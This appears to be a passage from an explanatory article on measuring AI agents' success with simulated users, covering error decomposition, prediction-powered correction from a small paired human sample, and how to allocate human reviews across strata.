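Even with correct labels, an overall score can be wrong because the mix of users is wrong or because simulated users get different results from people. Write $W_h$ for the true share of stratum $h$ and $W'_h$ for the share the evaluator assumed, $q_h$ for the agent's success rate with simulated users and $p_h$ for its rate with people. The total error then splits exactly:

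$$\sum_h W'_h q_h - \sum_h W_h p_h = \underbrace{\sum_h (W'_h - W_h)\,q_h}_{\text{wrong mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_h W_h\,(q_h - p_h)}_{\text{wrong behaviour}}$$

In an invented example, a shop's agent succeeds with 90% of simulated cooperative users and 58% of simulated uncooperative ones, but with only 80% of cooperative people and 50% of uncooperative people. The shop assumes that 70% of its customers are cooperative, but the true share is 80%.

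| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the assumed mix | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 58 | 80.4% |
| True rate with customers | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 | 74.0% |
| Error from the wrong mix | −0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 58 | −3.2 points |
| Error from wrong behaviour | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 | +9.6 points |

Reweighting to the true shares removes only the first error. Here it moves the score further from the truth, from 80.4% to 83.6%, because the two errors had partly cancelled. The shop should still correct the mix, since it can't count on the errors cancelling, but it shouldn't assume that the corrected score is closer to the truth.

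### Precise answers about simulated people

Running more simulated conversations doesn't reduce the behaviour error either. If the shop ran 1,000 in each group, its reweighted score would be 83.6% with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and the true rate of 74% would be far outside that range.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* gives a real example of narrow confidence intervals that don't overlap. In one study, 400 personas read versions of a contract from an accounting firm. When GPT-5.6-Sol played the personas, revising the payment and liability terms raised the share willing to sign as written or with minor changes by 28.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24.1 to 32.9). When Claude Opus 5 played the same personas, the increase was 9.25 points (6.4 to 12.1). Using four times as many personas would roughly halve the width of both intervals but would not bring the two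 estimates closer together.

Each interval covers only the variation within one simulation, with its particular model, personas and task. The paper warns that even agreement between models doesn't show how closely simulated users match real ones, because the models can share a mistake. Another of its studies asked simulated patients in India about taking their medication, and all 212 whose answers could be fully scored counted as failing to take it properly. The usual formula would put the rate between 98% and 100%, but it is more sensible to conclude, as the paper also suggests, that the questionnaire or the simulation may be faulty.

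### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

To measure the behaviour error, an evaluator needs some results from people. Testing only with people would avoid the problem but is expensive. Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Applied to simulated users, it starts from the simulated success rate and adds the average difference between human and simulated results on a smaller set of paired cases:

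$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - x_j\right)$$

The first sum covers $N$ simulated conversations, where $x_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second covers $n$ further cases that the agent handled once with a person (result $y_j$) and once with a simulated user (result $x_j$). The stratified version corrects each stratum separately and then applies the population shares:

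$$\hat S = \sum_h W_h\left[\bar x_h + \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{j=1}^{n_h}\left(y_{hj} - x_{hj}\right)\right]$$

where $\bar x_h$ is the average over the simulated-only conversations in stratum $h$. Suppose the shop adds 100 paired cases in each group to its 1,000 simulated conversations.

| | Cooperative | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | 80% | 20% |
| Success in 1,000 simulated conversations | 90% | 58% |
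| Paired cases: success with the simulated user | 91 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Paired cases: success with the person | 81 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Correction | −10 points | −8 points |
| Corrected rate | 80% | 50% |

The corrected overall score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50, or 74%. Using the 200 human results alone would give 75.2%.

The simulation adds precision only if the paired results tend to agree case by case. Suppose that in the cooperative pairs, the agent succeeded with only the simulated user 11 times and with only the person once, and that in the uncooperative pairs these counts were 10 and 2. The standard error of the corrected score is then 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the human results alone. The 1,000 simulated conversations per group therefore reduce the standard error about as much as 65 extra human conversations would. Unlimited simulated conversations would reduce it only to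 2.7 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

When human and simulated results agree less closely, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human average alone. If the two sets of results are equally variable, their correlation has to be above 0.5 for the basic formula to help. Evaluators can reduce the risk by multiplying the simulated results by a coefficient between 0 and 1 in both places where they appear in the formula. A coefficient of 0 gives the human average, and 1 gives the full correction.

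The human comparisons on τ-bench suggest a small coefficient, nearer 0.1 than 1. When the agent's success with simulated users differed by 60 points between tasks, its success with people differed by only about eight points. However, this evidence comes from just six tasks.

### Where should the human effort go?

Two 2026 papers examine how to divide a limited number of human reviews when people and a language model acting as a judge rate the same material.

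Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews a study needs. Let $n^*$ be the number it would need without a judge, and $R^2$ the squared correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the judge. However many items the judge rates, the number of human reviews can't fall below

$$n_{\min} = n^*\,(1-R^2)$$

A study that would otherwise need 200 human reviews needs at least 60 if $R^2$ is 0.7 and at least 180 if it is 0.1. In the shop's cooperative group, the pairs above have a correlation of about 0.56, so $R^2$ is about 0.31 and the shop would still need at least 69% of the human conversations it would otherwise need.

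Kim also shows that more human reviews should go to strata where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one example, the judge rates 500 items in each of two strata, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best design needs 94 human reviews, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. A deliberately poor allocation of 150 in the first and 45 in the second is no more precise, but by Kim's formula an even split would need only about 102 reviews. The largest saving Kim reports over reviewing every stratum at the same rate is 12.9%.

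Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, are more cautious about uneven allocation. They took sets of AI answers that people had already rated, estimated the average rating from about a quarter of the ratings, and compared each estimate with the full human average. They first drew a proportional stratified sample, with the answers sorted into ten groups by automatic score. This captured most of the useful information, so even the best fixed linear correction using the scores reduced mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

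One version of Neyman allocation estimates each group's variation from the automatic scores. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top group were almost perfect, so the method cut that group's human reviews from 25 to 5, even though people had approved only 77% of its answers.

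Human testing is also useful in cases where the agent always succeeds with simulated users, because an overly helpful simulator hides failures in those cases. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups. For an agent test, that means grouping cases by simulated success rate within each user stratum and having people test cases from every group, including the easiest. Kim's result supports running extra human conversations in groups where earlier paired results show that the simulator predicts poorly.

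Neither paper's savings should be expected to carry over unchanged to simulated users. A judge and a person rate the same answer, but a simulated user and a person have separate conversations, which can end differently by chance. Averaging several simulated runs of each case removes some of this chance variation, but the human result still comes from a single attempt.

Both methods also need paired data, which most companies would have to collect. The shop could pick past customers at random within each stratum, classify them by their opening messages, and give simulated users the same orders and goals. The human and simulated conversations must use the same version of the agent. Otherwise, the correction will include the effects of changes in the agent as well as differences between human and simulated users.

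*TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated feedback on a coding agent with 790 moments from real sessions with five AI researchers. The simulator was good at predicting when a researcher would correct the agent, scoring 0.906 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But when a researcher made a correction, the simulator identified the preference behind it only 66.8% of the time. A test that only counted corrections would therefore rate the simulator as close to human, even though an agent that acted on its feedback would often fix the wrong thing.
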